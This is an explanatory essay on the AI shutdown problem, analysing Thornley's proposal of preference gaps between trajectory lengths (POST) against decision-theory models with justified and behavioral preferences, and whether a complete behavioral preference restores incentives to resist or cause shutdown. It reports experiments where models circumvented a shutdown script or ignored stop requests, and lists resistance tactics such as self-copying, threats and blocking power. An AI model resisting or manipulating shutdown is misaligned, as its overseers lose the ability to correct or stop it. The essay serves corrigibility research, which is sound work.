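# Can an AI agent with preference gaps about shutdown still act on a complete preference?

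## The shutdown problem and agents with two preferences

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing an artificial agent that people can switch off whenever they want to, and that does useful work the rest of the time. Nate Soares and colleagues posed it in 2015 as part of a wider study of "corrigible" agents, meaning agents that tolerate correction by the people who run them. Much of the recent work starts from a narrower version by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. In that version people have a button that sends a shutdown signal. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks for an agent that will

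1. shut down when someone presses the button,
2. not try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button, and
3. otherwise pursue goals competently.

Any one of these is easy to get by itself. For example, a machine that does nothing is safe to switch off. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, is both good at its games and easy to switch off, but only because it doesn't know that anyone could switch it off and couldn't interfere if it did. An agent that understands the wider world and has tools to act in it could resist by copying itself to another server, making promises or threats, or blocking access to its power supply. It may also have a reason to resist, since for many goals an agent can achieve more if it keeps running.

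Thornley's forum post *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution* explains the worry behind the ban on causing shutdown, which is that an agent could get people to press the button by behaving in ways they won't like. The ban may still look odd, since such an agent at least ends up off. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the ban because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it. That is a fair point about catastrophes, but it is weaker for an agent with an ordinary job, where trying to get shut down is just a way of failing to do the job.

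Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, took recordings of AI agents and developers working on computing tasks, cut each recording at some point, inserted a request to stop, and looked at what seven current models did next. The models could check a signature to find out whether the request came from the authorized operator. Across 63,000 trials, they mostly stopped. The rate of non-compliance was between 0.8 and 3.6 percent depending on the set of tasks, though one model, Qwen 3.8 27B, failed to comply in 11.7 percent of trials on one set. In the sessions recorded from real developers, 60.8 percent of the failures came after the model had verified the request. Without the signature check, some models failed to comply much more often (Fable 5's rate rose from 0 to 23 percent on one set of tasks). These results bear on the first requirement, but they tell us little about whether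 a model would spend effort to keep people from making the request, because each trial began with the request already delivered.

Other evidence is harder to interpret. In an experiment that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues warned thirteen models partway through a list of math problems that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models got around the script between 88 and 95 percent of the time. But researchers at DeepMind later found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained how to comply. Thorstad concludes that such results support some resistance in some situations, but that much more evidence is needed to show that it would lead to catastrophe. He may well be right about that, but which preferences would give an agent a reason to resist can be studied separately, mostly through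 decision theory.

### Trajectories, lotteries and gaps

In Thornley's framework, time moves in discrete steps, and the agent picks an action at each step. A *trajectory* is one possible life of the agent, from its start to its shutdown, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. For an agent that cares only about paperclips, we can write a trajectory as a list of the number of paperclips it makes at each step. For example, (5, 4, shutdown) is a trajectory of length 2 in which the agent makes five paperclips, then four, and is then shut down.

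Agents rarely know which trajectory an action will lead to, so they choose between *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over trajectories. The probabilities are the agent's own beliefs. Two lotteries are *same-length* if they give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory-lengths, even if the probabilities differ greatly. For example, an action that makes early shutdown 99 percent likely and one that makes it 1 percent likely count as same-length lotteries if both leave the same lengths possible.

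An agent has *complete* preferences if, for any two lotteries, it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Being indifferent is stricter than having no preference, so an agent's preferences can be incomplete. Thornley's forum post illustrates the difference with a choice of careers, to which we can add salaries. Suppose you have no preference between a job as an accountant at $60,000 a year and a job as a clown at $50,000. You are then offered the same clown job at $51,000, which you prefer to the clown job at $50,000. Do you also prefer it to the accountant job?

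If you are indifferent between being an accountant and being a clown, any improvement or worsening of either job will give you a preference. You would therefore have to prefer whichever job paid an extra $1,000. But most people who lack a preference between the two jobs would still lack one if either paid $1,000 more. They have a *preference gap*, which is a lack of preference that survives some improvement or worsening of one of the options. Completeness rules out preference gaps, so indifference is the only way to lack a preference if your preferences are complete.

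*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) traces doubts about completeness to Leonard Savage, who discussed as early as 1954 how hard it is to tell indifference from incompleteness. It lists Savage, Robert Aumann and Truman Bewley among those who denied that rationality requires complete preferences. A single choice between accountant and clown can't distinguish indifference from a preference gap, since someone with either might toss a coin. The third job offer makes it possible to tell them apart.

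Work on shutdown mostly uses "preference" to describe an agent's behavior, though the word could also refer to something the agent represents internally or a verdict it would give if asked. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition on which an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would deterministically choose X over Y in a choice between the two. The agent lacks a preference if and only if it would choose stochastically, sometimes taking X and sometimes Y. An experimenter can therefore look for gaps by observing choices. An agent with a gap between the two careers picks at random between accountant and clown, and between accountant and better-paid clown, but always picks the better-paid clown over the worse-paid one.

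(Thornley's 2024 paper works differently. It takes "weakly prefers", or ranks at least as high, as a basic notion, and says that an agent has a gap when it weakly prefers neither option to the other. Choice comes in through a separate assumption, that the agent reliably avoids any action it ranks strictly below another available one. On that approach an agent's preferences and its choices are two things, joined by an assumption. On the behavioral definition they are one thing. The difference is harmless in most discussions of shutdown and will turn out to matter a lot in this one.)

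### Why gaps might help with shutdown

The career example has the same structure as a short argument in the forum post for why complete preferences cause trouble. The argument considers an agent that makes money for its users. To be useful, the agent must prefer some trajectories to others of the same length. For instance, it prefers a long life in which it earns $2 to a long life in which it earns $1. The argument then compares both long lives with some short life.

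If the agent lacks a preference between the short life and the $2 long life, then by completeness it is indifferent between them. Since it prefers the $2 long life to the $1 long life, it must also prefer the short life to the $1 long life. If it instead lacks a preference between the short life and the $1 long life, similar reasoning shows that it prefers the $2 long life to the short life. So the agent has a preference in at least one of these two comparisons, both of which are between lives of different lengths. An agent with such a preference plausibly has, in some situations, a reason to make the preferred length more probable, and so to interfere with the button.

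The argument needs only one preference between same-length trajectories, and a useful agent will have thousands. Three theorems in Thornley's 2024 paper make the difficulty more precise. One is that agents patient enough to be useful will accept losses now to prevent or cause a later button press. Cullen and colleagues point out that these theorems and the others in the literature share one condition, completeness.

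A designer could instead try to build an agent that always does what people want, or one trained to be averse to touching the shutdown button. Thornley objects to relying on the aversion because the agent might learn to avoid only the forms of tampering it met in training. A third approach is to put the shutdown instruction above everything else. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose lexicographic utilities, under which no amount of success at the task can make up for evading a shutdown instruction. They also use incomplete preferences, but to represent people who cannot compare two options.

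Thornley's own proposal is to give up completeness in one particular place. He calls the condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. It has two parts:

1. When two trajectories have the same length, the agent will often prefer one to the other.
2. When their lengths differ, it never prefers either.

By the argument just given, the first part implies that the lack of preference in the second must consist largely of gaps rather than indifference. The money-making agent prefers the $2 long life to the $1 long life but has no preference between either long life and the short one. In a simple world where every action leads to a known trajectory, such an agent would pick a length at random and then take the best trajectory of that length.

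Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, addresses the worry that an agent that picks between trajectory-lengths at random would resist shutdown on the toss of a coin. Thornley argues that an agent competent enough to be deployed will never face a choice between known lengths, because it won't treat any length as impossible given one action and possible given another. If it did, and it updated its beliefs by conditioning on evidence, no later evidence could change its mind about the length it had ruled out, and it would accept bets against that length on any terms. So its real choices, including the choice between resisting and allowing shutdown, are all between same-length lotteries. POST doesn't require the agent to choose at random between these lotteries, but it doesn't determine which one the agent will choose either. That depends on something more than the agent's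 preference gaps.

### One preference for reasons, another for choices

Economists have a well-developed model of someone who has to act despite gaps in their preferences. It comes from work on ambiguity, where a decision maker doesn't know enough to put a single probability on what might happen. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) observe in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* that the preferences a person can solidly justify are often incomplete, "yet decisions eventually have to be made." They therefore give the decision maker two preferences. A choice is objectively rational if the decision maker can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince the decision maker that it is wrong.

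The labels "objective" and "subjective" are slightly misleading. The paper itself suggests a plainer reading, with an incomplete relation for the choices a decision maker can justify and a complete relation for the choices they will eventually make. The names *justified preference* and *behavioral preference* reflect that reading. *Objective rationality and uncertainty averse preferences* (Cerreia-Vioglio, 2016) draws a similar contrast between the rankings a decision maker is sure of and the rankings they express if they have to choose.

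If the justified preference ranks one option at least as high as another, so does the behavioral preference. The behavioral preference also ranks the options that the justified preference leaves unranked. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) calls the result a *completion*, meaning a complete relation that contains the incomplete one. In the model of Gilboa and colleagues, the completion follows the cautious maxmin rule, which ranks options by their lowest expected utility across all the probability functions the decision maker admits.

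One of their examples shows how a completion fills a preference gap. A decision maker has no information about which of two possible states of the world is more likely. One bet pays 1 in the first state and nothing in the second, and the other pays the reverse. The justified preference doesn't rank the bets. But the decision maker has to take one, and might treat them as equivalent because the situation is symmetrical.

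We can extend the example by adding a cent to the first bet in every state. The justified preference still doesn't rank the two bets, because the second still pays far more in the second state. But the behavioral preference now ranks the first bet higher, because it treated the original bets as equal, surely favors a bet with an extra cent over the same bet without it, and is complete and transitive. The decision maker therefore takes the first bet every time. The behavioral preference has indifference where the justified preference has a gap, and since an extra cent breaks that indifference, an observer who saw only the choices would find no gap.

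The need to act doesn't force an agent to have a second preference of this kind. *Constructive Decision Theory* reports a standard defence of completeness, which is that people do make choices in the end, but someone who can't compare two options can still pick one at random and pick the other next week. Benavoli and colleagues make this point about people who label data for AI training. If the procedure forces them to choose between answers they find incomparable, they may randomize and sometimes reverse themselves, and a system that learns from their choices will treat them as irrational. On the behavioral definition, choosing randomly in this way is what counts as lacking a preference. An agent with a preference gap can therefore act in at least two ways. It can leave the gap open and choose by chance, or close it with a rule that applies only to action.

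### Allow and Resist

We can use a small example from Thornley's 2025 paper to check what each approach implies for shutdown. Suppose the designers have failed to align their agent with what people want, and it cares only about paperclips. It recognizes that people want to shut it down, and it can allow this or resist. Resisting uses up resources that would have made one paperclip at the first timestep, but makes the agent much more likely to be running at the second.

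| | Life of length 1 | Life of length 2 | Expected total of paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | (1, shutdown) with probability 0.9 | (1, 2, shutdown) with probability 0.1 | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 |
| Resist | (0, shutdown) with probability 0.1 | (0, 2, shutdown) with probability 0.9 | 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer, an agent that chooses whatever has the highest expected total, resists because doing so gives it an advantage of 0.6 paperclips. It gives up one paperclip for certain, but raises the probability of reaching the second timestep by 0.8. That timestep is worth two paperclips, so the expected gain is 1.6. The agent would still come out ahead if it had to give up one and a half paperclips, provided it had that many. It doesn't need to value its own survival, because the extra running time matters only for the paperclips it makes in it.

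An agent that obeys POST prefers (1, shutdown) to (0, shutdown) and (1, 2, shutdown) to (0, 2, shutdown). Both preferences favor Allow. The only comparison that could favor Resist is between two paperclips in a longer life, (0, 2, shutdown), and one in a shorter life, (1, shutdown), and the agent has a preference gap between those. Since Allow and Resist are same-length lotteries, POST alone permits a preference for either one. Thornley uses POST and a further condition to argue for Neutrality, which says that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between trajectory-lengths. A neutral agent allows shutdown.

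That argument assumes that the gaps are in the agent's choices. Suppose instead that they are only in its justified preference. The agent then cannot defend ranking (0, 2, shutdown) over (1, shutdown), which is consistent with POST, but it acts on a complete behavioral preference that fills the gaps. It could fill them by counting paperclips regardless of a trajectory's length. This keeps both of the same-length rankings in the example and ranks all the other pairs of trajectories too. The ordinary maximizer also ranks trajectories this way, and it resists shutdown.

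There are many other ways to fill the gaps, some much more cautious than counting paperclips, and some that ignore how probable each length of life is. Does every complete behavioral preference bring back the incentive to resist or cause shutdown, or do only some? And is it enough for the designer to put gaps in the preference that the agent can justify, or must they be in the one that settles what it does?

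## Why the standard two-preference model does not fit gaps about shutdown timing

The two-preference model that Gilboa and colleagues published in 2010 has an axiom that rules out preference gaps about when an agent shuts down. The model would otherwise suit these questions, because it describes a decision maker who can't justify a preference between some options but still acts on a complete preference. Its theorems derive that behavior from a short list of axioms, so if the model allowed gaps about shutdown timing, we could use it to work out whether an agent with such gaps resists shutdown.

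### Acts and the two rules

The model starts from a set of outcomes, which we can take to be trajectories. A lottery assigns probabilities to outcomes, and the decision maker knows these probabilities. A set of *states of the world* covers everything whose probability the decision maker may not know. An *act* specifies a lottery for each state. For example, a bet on a coin you know is fair is a lottery. A bet on next year's copper price is an act, because it gives you one outcome if the price rises and another if it falls.

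A *constant act* gives the same lottery in every state, and that lottery can be a gamble. The bet on the fair coin is a constant act because its odds are even whatever happens to copper.

The decision maker has one utility function over outcomes and a set C of probability functions over states, which contains every probability function they are prepared to admit. For an act f and a probability function p, let E_p(f) be the expected utility of f when the states have the probabilities in p. The two preferences are then:

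- Justified preference: f ranks at least as high as g if and only if E_p(f) ≥ E_p(g) for every p in C.
- Behavioral preference: f ranks at least as high as g if and only if the lowest value of E_p(f), over all p in C, is at least as high as the lowest value of E_p(g).

So the justified preference follows the *unanimity rule*, and the behavioral preference follows the *maxmin rule*. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* treats C as a panel of experts who agree on what outcomes are worth but disagree on how likely the states are. Under the unanimity rule, the decision maker prefers one act to another only if every expert agrees. Under the maxmin rule, the decision maker judges each act by the expert most pessimistic about it, who may be a different expert for each act.

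In the earlier example of two opposite bets, each paying 1 in one state and nothing in the other, the decision maker admits every probability function. Each bet's expected utility therefore ranges from 0 to 1, so the unanimity rule leaves the bets unranked and the maxmin rule assigns both a value of 0.

### What each axiom contributes

Both preferences must be transitive and continuous, and neither can be indifferent between everything. They must also respect dominance, so an act that gives at least as good a lottery in every state ranks at least as high.

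The justified preference also satisfies Independence. If we mix f and g with the same third act, in the same proportions, the mixtures rank the same way that f and g did. The behavioral preference satisfies this only when the third act is constant, because a constant act can't provide a hedge. The two opposite bets show how another act can. Each has a worst case of 0, so they tie. If we mix each half and half with the first bet, the first bet is unchanged, but the second becomes a mixture that pays an expected half in either state, so its worst case is one half. The hedge has broken the tie, and Gilboa and colleagues see nothing embarrassing in a decision maker who values that.

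Three further axioms connect the two preferences:

- Consistency: if the justified preference ranks f at least as high as g, so does the behavioral preference.
- Caution: if g is any act, f is a constant act, and the justified preference does not rank g at least as high as f, then the behavioral preference ranks f at least as high as g.
- Default to Certainty: under the same conditions as in Caution, the behavioral preference ranks f strictly above g.

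Consistency makes the behavioral preference a completion of the justified one. It carries over only weak rankings, so a strict justified preference can become a tie in behavior. Consistency alone would let a decision maker apply the maxmin rule to a much smaller set of probability functions within C. If their behavior also satisfied full Independence, that set would shrink to a single probability function, and they would be an ordinary expected utility maximizer acting on one member of C.

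Caution removes this freedom. Suppose an uncertain act has a worst case of 2, but the decision maker behaves as if it were worth 4, and the alternative is a constant act worth 3. The justified preference doesn't rank the uncertain act at least as high as the constant act, because some admissible probability function values the uncertain act at 2. Caution therefore requires the decision maker to rank the constant act at least as high, but they prefer the uncertain act because they value it at 4. The same argument rules out any value above the worst case.

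By the paper's Theorem 3, the axioms on each preference, together with Consistency and Caution, hold if and only if a single utility function and a single set C represent both preferences, the justified one by unanimity and the behavioral one by maxmin. The set C is unique, and the utility function is unique apart from its zero point and unit.

Theorem 4 replaces Caution with Default to Certainty and assumes less about the behavioral preference, only that it is complete, transitive and continuous. Every uncertain act has a constant equivalent, meaning a constant act that the behavioral preference ranks equally high. The justified preference must rank the uncertain act at least as high as this equivalent, because otherwise Default to Certainty would make the behavioral preference rank the equivalent strictly higher. The equivalent is therefore worth no more than the uncertain act's worst case.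 It also can't be worth less. If it were, some slightly better constant act would still be no better than the worst case. The justified preference would rank the uncertain act at least as high as that better constant act, and by Consistency the behavioral preference would too. The uncertain act would then rank strictly above its own equivalent, which is a contradiction.

Theorem 4 shows that extreme behavior requires little. A decision maker who resolves every doubt in favor of the constant act, and is otherwise coherent, follows the maxmin rule exactly. Gilboa and colleagues call the assumption that doubts are resolved this way Caution. They describe it as demanding and acknowledge the common complaint that judging acts by their worst case is unreasonable.

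### Gaps in belief and gaps in taste

The axiom that conflicts with preference gaps about shutdown timing is C-Completeness, which requires the justified preference to rank any two constant acts. Gilboa and colleagues include it so that gaps don't come from difficulty in deciding what one prefers under certainty. Every gap in their model therefore comes from not knowing how likely the states are.

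An agent that obeys POST has a different kind of gap, between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory that the agent is certain to get is a constant act, so C-Completeness requires the justified preference to rank short trajectories against long ones. Thornley's argument needs no more completeness than this. If the justified preference ranks every pair of trajectories, the agent can't lack preferences between trajectories of different lengths and still prefer one long trajectory to another.

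The same problem arises for choices with uncertain results. Allow leads to a life of length 1 with probability 0.9, and Resist does so with probability 0.1. Because these probabilities are definite, both options are lotteries, which the 2010 model treats as constant acts. A constant act has the same expected utility under every probability function in C, so the unanimity rule and the maxmin rule give the same ranking of constant acts, leaving no gap for Caution to fill. In Thornley's framework, the agent has one definite probability for each trajectory given each action, so the unmodified 2010 model would treat it as an ordinary expected utility maximizer.

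Economists distinguish between gaps in belief and gaps in taste. *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty* (Ok, Ortoleva and Riella, 2012) calls them "indecisiveness in beliefs" and "indecisiveness in tastes", and *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2020) defines separate measures of the two. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the decision maker has all the relevant information. Someone who can't choose between two bets on the price of copper can choose once they know the price. But someone who can't choose between being an accountant and being a clown may already know what both jobs are like. POST requires a gap that survives full information, since it applies to trajectories that the agent knows it will get.

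The 2010 model was built for ambiguity, so none of this is a defect in it. The 2010 paper notes in a footnote that incomplete tastes also produce incomplete preferences, and it refers readers elsewhere. Later work on completions often keeps the restriction. Cerreia-Vioglio allows a wider range of cautious rules for behavior, but his justified preference still follows the unanimity rule over probability functions. *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2020) models people who struggle to compare acts with many different possible results and who fall back on simpler acts as a cautious lower bound. The gaps in that model come from complexity rather than ambiguity, but C-Completeness is still one of its basic conditions.

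### Could the timing gap be a gap in belief?

A defender of the 2010 model could reply that agents don't know what will happen if they keep running. Perhaps a designer could give an agent gaps about shutdown by making it unsure what shutdown would lead to. We can test this with a small calculation.

Suppose an agent's utility is the number of paperclips that exist at the end. If it shuts down now, there will be 3. If it continues, it will melt those down for a larger batch, which will yield 10 paperclips if a supplier delivers and none otherwise. The agent accepts any probability of delivery from 0.2 to 0.8 as reasonable. Continuing therefore has an expected utility between 2 and 8. Because the certain 3 from shutdown falls within that range, the agent isn't justified in preferring either option. This is a preference gap rather than indifference, because it would remain even if shutdown left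 3.5 paperclips.

The behavioral preference assigns continuing its worst-case value, 2 paperclips, and assigns shutdown 3. So the agent prefers shutdown, and if it would otherwise keep running, it would give up anything less than one paperclip to cause a shutdown.

With the roles reversed, there will be 3 paperclips for sure if the agent continues. If it shuts down, people will give its materials to a newer machine, which will make 10 paperclips or none, again with a probability of success anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. The justified preference has the same gap as before, but the agent now accepts a loss to keep running.

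| | Value of continuing | Value of shutdown | What the maxmin agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing is uncertain | 2 to 8 | 3 | Pays up to 1 to cause shutdown |
| Shutdown is uncertain | 3 | 2 to 8 | Pays up to 1 to resist shutdown |
| Continuing is uncertain, after new evidence | 5 to 8 | 3 | Pays up to 2 to resist shutdown |

So the maxmin rule makes the agent favor whichever option is less ambiguous, and whether that is shutdown depends on the circumstances. A less cautious completion would do no better. If the agent settled on a single probability of delivery in the first case, it would give something up to resist shutdown if that probability were above 0.3, and to cause shutdown if it were below. It would do neither only if the probability were exactly 0.3.

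In the last row of the table, the agent learns that the probability of delivery is at least 0.5. Continuing is then worth at least 5 and ranks above shutdown under every admissible probability function. This closes the gap, and the agent can now justify giving something up to resist shutdown. Bayesian updating can also close the gap. In *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, the decision maker updates each probability function in the set separately. Suppose the agent sees an email that is four times as likely if the supplier is going to deliver. The lowest probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and the highest from 0.8 to about 0.94, so this one email gives the agent a justified preference for staying on.

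(That rule has another problem. If a decision maker fills the remaining gaps by maxmin at each stage, they can make a choice today that they will regret tomorrow, after news that they knew was coming. The paper's remedy is to add probability functions to the set, which leaves more acts unranked by the justified preference.)

The designer could make the gap immune to evidence by having the agent admit every probability of delivery from 0 to 1. Updating leaves 0 at 0 and 1 at 1, so no email would narrow the range. But then no email would teach the agent anything about the supplier, and an agent that can't learn whether its plans will work isn't much use. It would also value continuing at 0, and so would give up as many as three paperclips to cause shutdown. I think this is a general difficulty with the belief-based approach, because a useful agent has to learn what follows from its actions,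 and what it learns can close gaps that depend on not knowing.

### Sets of utility functions

We can model preference gaps that survive full information by keeping a single probability function and allowing many utility functions. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern remarked in 1944 that doing without completeness would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but they didn't develop the idea. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) does. It applies the unanimity rule to utility functions instead of experts, so the decision maker ranks one lottery at least as high as another if and only if its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function in some set.

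Dubra and colleagues prove that a transitive preference over lotteries has a representation of this kind if and only if it satisfies Independence and a continuity condition. (The theorem also assumes that the set of outcomes is compact, which any finite set is.) These conditions do not require the decision maker to rank outcomes that are certain.

We can represent a POST-obeying preference for the paperclip agent with a set of utility functions, one for every value of k from −5 to 5. The utility of a trajectory is its number of paperclips, plus a bonus k if its length is 2. Two trajectories of the same length get the same bonus, so every utility function ranks them by paperclips. The ranking of trajectories of different lengths depends on k. For example, (1, shutdown) has utility 1 and (0, 2, shutdown) has utility 2 + k, which is higher if k is above −1 and lower if k is below −1. No trajectory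 in the example has more than three paperclips, so the bonus can outweigh any difference in paperclips, in either direction.

With these utility functions, the expected utility of Allow is 1.2 + 0.1k and that of Resist is 1.8 + 0.9k. Resist's is higher when k is above −0.75, and Allow's is higher when k is below −0.75. The justified preference therefore does not rank the two options, which leaves a gap for a behavioral preference to fill.

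The designer has to choose the set of utility functions carefully. Suppose that trajectories can also have length 3, and that the bonus is k for each timestep after the first. A coin toss between a trajectory of length 1 and a trajectory of length 3, each with three paperclips, has an average bonus of k. A trajectory of length 2 with no paperclips has the same bonus, so every utility function ranks the coin toss higher by three paperclips. The agent therefore strictly prefers the coin toss to the length-2 trajectory, even though it doesn't prefer either of the toss's possible outcomes to that trajectory.

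In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, Lederman (2023) argues that preferences like this are a mistake. His axiom of Negative Dominance says that if someone strictly prefers one lottery to another, they must strictly prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. He shows that this axiom conflicts with Independence when preferences have a rich enough structure of gaps, and all representations by sets of utility functions imply Independence. He therefore gives up Independence. A less drastic fix works in the shutdown example: give each length its own bonus and let the bonuses vary separately. The bonuses then no longer cancel, so there is a preference gap between the coin toss and the life of length 2.

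An agent could have gaps in both belief and taste. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) lists the ways to represent them: a set of probability functions, a set of utility functions, one set of each, or a set of probability-utility pairs. *Subjective Expected Utility With Incomplete Preferences* (Galaabaatar and Karni, 2013) gives axioms for preferences represented by many probability functions and many utility functions. A realistic agent may well need both, but sets of utility functions are enough to study POST, because its gaps remain even when the agent's probabilities are definite.

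### A cautious completion for tastes

Dubra and colleagues show that an agent with many utility functions could act on just one. For any preference that satisfies their conditions, a single utility function preserves all of its strict preferences and ties. In the paperclip example, setting k to 0 gives such a function, and an agent that acts on it is the ordinary maximizer that resists shutdown. Nobody could recover the original gaps from that function, since it ranks everything.

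Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2015), in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect*, offer an alternative that is closer in spirit to the maxmin rule. They study lotteries over sums of money. A *cautious completion* of an incomplete preference is a second preference that meets three conditions:

1. It is complete and transitive, ranks larger sure sums above smaller ones, and treats every lottery as exactly as good as some sure sum.
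2. It keeps every weak ranking of the incomplete preference.
3. If the incomplete preference does not rank a lottery at least as high as a sure sum, the completion ranks the sure sum strictly higher.

The third condition is Default to Certainty applied to tastes, or in the paper's words, "when in doubt, go with certainty." If the incomplete preference satisfies Independence and continuity and ranks larger sure sums above smaller ones, it has exactly one cautious completion. The decision maker values a lottery by finding its *certainty equivalent* (the sure sum that is exactly as good) under each utility function and taking the lowest. For example, someone might think that an even chance of $10,000 or nothing is worth between $3,500 and $4,500. They would then pay at most $3,500 for it.

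Different utility functions have no common unit, so a rule that ranks options by their lowest expected utility, as the maxmin rule does with probability functions, can reverse its choice when one function is rescaled. Suppose a decision maker admits two utility functions, the number of dollars and its square root, and must choose between a sure $36 and a lottery with an even chance of $100 or nothing. The lottery has expected utilities of 50 and 5, and the sure $36 has utilities of 36 and 6. The lowest values are 5 and 6, so the rule picks the sure $36. Multiplying the square root function by 100 changes none of its rankings, so the justified preference stays the same. But the lowest values are now 50 for the lottery and 36 for the sure $36, so the rule picks the lottery. Certainty equivalents avoid this problem because they are all in dollars. The lottery is worth $50 under one function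 and $25 under the other, whatever units we use, so the cautious completion picks the sure $36.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also show that such a person's choices cannot be distinguished from those of someone who had complete preferences of the same form all along. The choices of an agent built this way would therefore not show whether they came from an incomplete preference.

Certainty equivalents work for money because everyone in the model agrees about sure sums. The utility functions disagree about risk, but they all increase with money. So although this is a model of gaps in taste, it still has no gaps between outcomes that are certain, and those are the gaps that POST requires. (The paper mentions work by Gil Riella that constructs a cautious completion for gaps in belief and taste together.)

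Applying the definition to trajectories requires a replacement for dollars. If we use paperclips in a life of length 1, the value of (0, 2, shutdown) is 2 + k, which can be anything from −3 to 7, so its lowest value is −3. If we use paperclips in a life of length 2 instead, the same trajectory is worth exactly 2 under every utility function, and the value of short lives varies. Caution therefore counts against long lives on the first scale and against short lives on the second, so when the designer chooses a scale, they also choose which length of life the agent will favor.

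## The view that a complete preference brings the incentives back

Thornley wants an agent that never gives anything up to make one length of life more likely than another. There is a simple argument that no useful agent with a complete behavioral preference can be like that. Sami Petersen gives a short version of it in the discussion beneath his post *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), which is about how agents with preference gaps can avoid leaving themselves worse off. Petersen argues that an agent with complete preferences over trajectories would strictly prefer some trajectories to others with a different shutdown time, so it would have a reason to shift probability between them by manipulating the button.

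John Wentworth, who disagrees with other parts of the post, makes the same point in reverse. Suppose an agent turns down every costly chance to change whether someone presses the button, but still works for better outcomes both when someone presses it and when nobody does. Wentworth argues that the preferences revealed by its choices must then have a gap.

If Petersen is right, gaps in the justified preference alone would do nothing to stop an agent from interfering with the button.

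### What Thornley's theorems establish

The fullest support for this view comes from the three theorems in Thornley's 2024 paper. The first theorem is about a moment when the agent can do one of three things:

- *Leave*: it leaves the button alone, and someone presses it with probability g.
- *Prevent*: it tries to stop people from pressing the button, which lowers the probability to f.
- *Cause*: it tries to get people to press the button, which raises the probability to h.

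The actions change nothing else. If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down at once. If nobody does, it carries on with the same prospects whichever action it took. P is the lottery the agent expects after a press, and U is the lottery it expects otherwise.

The theorem has six conditions:

1. Option Set Independence: how the agent ranks two lotteries doesn't depend on what else is available.
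2. Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would do at the next timestep, and uses the prediction to work out which lottery each action gives it.
3. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in which of the three actions it took.
4. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two things, it doesn't care about moving probability from one to the other.
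5. Transitivity.
6. Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher probability of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

An agent that meets these conditions and prefers U to P will reliably choose Prevent. If it prefers P to U, it will reliably choose Cause.

To see why, suppose the agent prefers U to P. A trajectory includes the action the agent took at the start, so there are three versions of U and three of P. The agent doesn't care which action it took, so it is indifferent between matching trajectories in different versions of U. By condition 4, it is therefore indifferent between the versions themselves. The same is true of P. Transitivity then implies that the agent prefers every version of U to every version of P.

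For the versions of P and U that go with Leave, Better Chances implies that the agent prefers getting P with probability f to getting P with probability g, with U otherwise in both cases, because f is smaller than g. Leave offers P with probability g. Prevent offers P with probability f, except that its trajectories record a different action, which the agent doesn't care about. So the agent prefers Prevent to Leave, and by the same reasoning it prefers Prevent to Cause. Thornley assumes that an agent reliably avoids any action it ranks strictly below another, so it chooses Prevent. If the agent prefers P to U, the same steps lead to Cause.

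Because of that assumption about choice, the theorem applies to the behavioral preference. An agent with two preferences could therefore satisfy POST in everything it can justify, and the theorem would still apply to it.

An agent with a preference gap between U and P can meet all six conditions, since completeness isn't one of them, and it then has no preference among the three actions. It might still choose Prevent by chance, because Prevent has no downside for the agent here. This is why Thornley's proposal relies on interference always having at least a slight downside. Completeness matters because it makes a lack of preference between U and P rare, which is the subject of the second theorem.

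Thornley's example is an agent that can discover zero to five facts in either a short life or a long one. Between lives of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, each short life can tie with at most one long life, so the agent can lack a preference in at most six pairs. In the other 30 or more, it strictly prefers either the short life or the long one. A designer would need a tie, which Thornley's 2025 paper describes as a "knife edge" because any improvement to either life breaks it.

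Thornley checks whether a useful agent could violate any condition of the first theorem and finds no clear candidate. An agent that violated Backward Induction wouldn't think even one timestep ahead. Better Chances, in his words, "seems like a precondition for minimally sensible action under uncertainty." He sees some promise in giving up Option Set Independence. Stuart Armstrong proposed doing this by adding a correction to the agent's utility function that varies to keep the agent indifferent to the button, but Soares and colleagues found several ways in which such agents fail to be shutdownable. A defender of complete preferences may think Thornley dismisses violations of Better Chances too quickly, but the rest of this case assumes the condition except where noted.

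The first theorem assumes that all three actions use no resources. Real interference would take time and computing power that an agent could use for its work, but the third theorem suggests that this may not deter it. Suppose that the fact-finding agent would rather discover 101 facts at the second timestep than 50 at the first, so it prefers (0, 101, shutdown) to (50, 0, shutdown). Suppose also that it doesn't care about an extra timestep in which it discovers nothing, so it is indifferent between (50, 0, shutdown) and (50, shutdown). By transitivity, it prefers (0, 101, shutdown) to (50, shutdown). It would therefore give up all 50 facts at the first timestep to still be running at the second.

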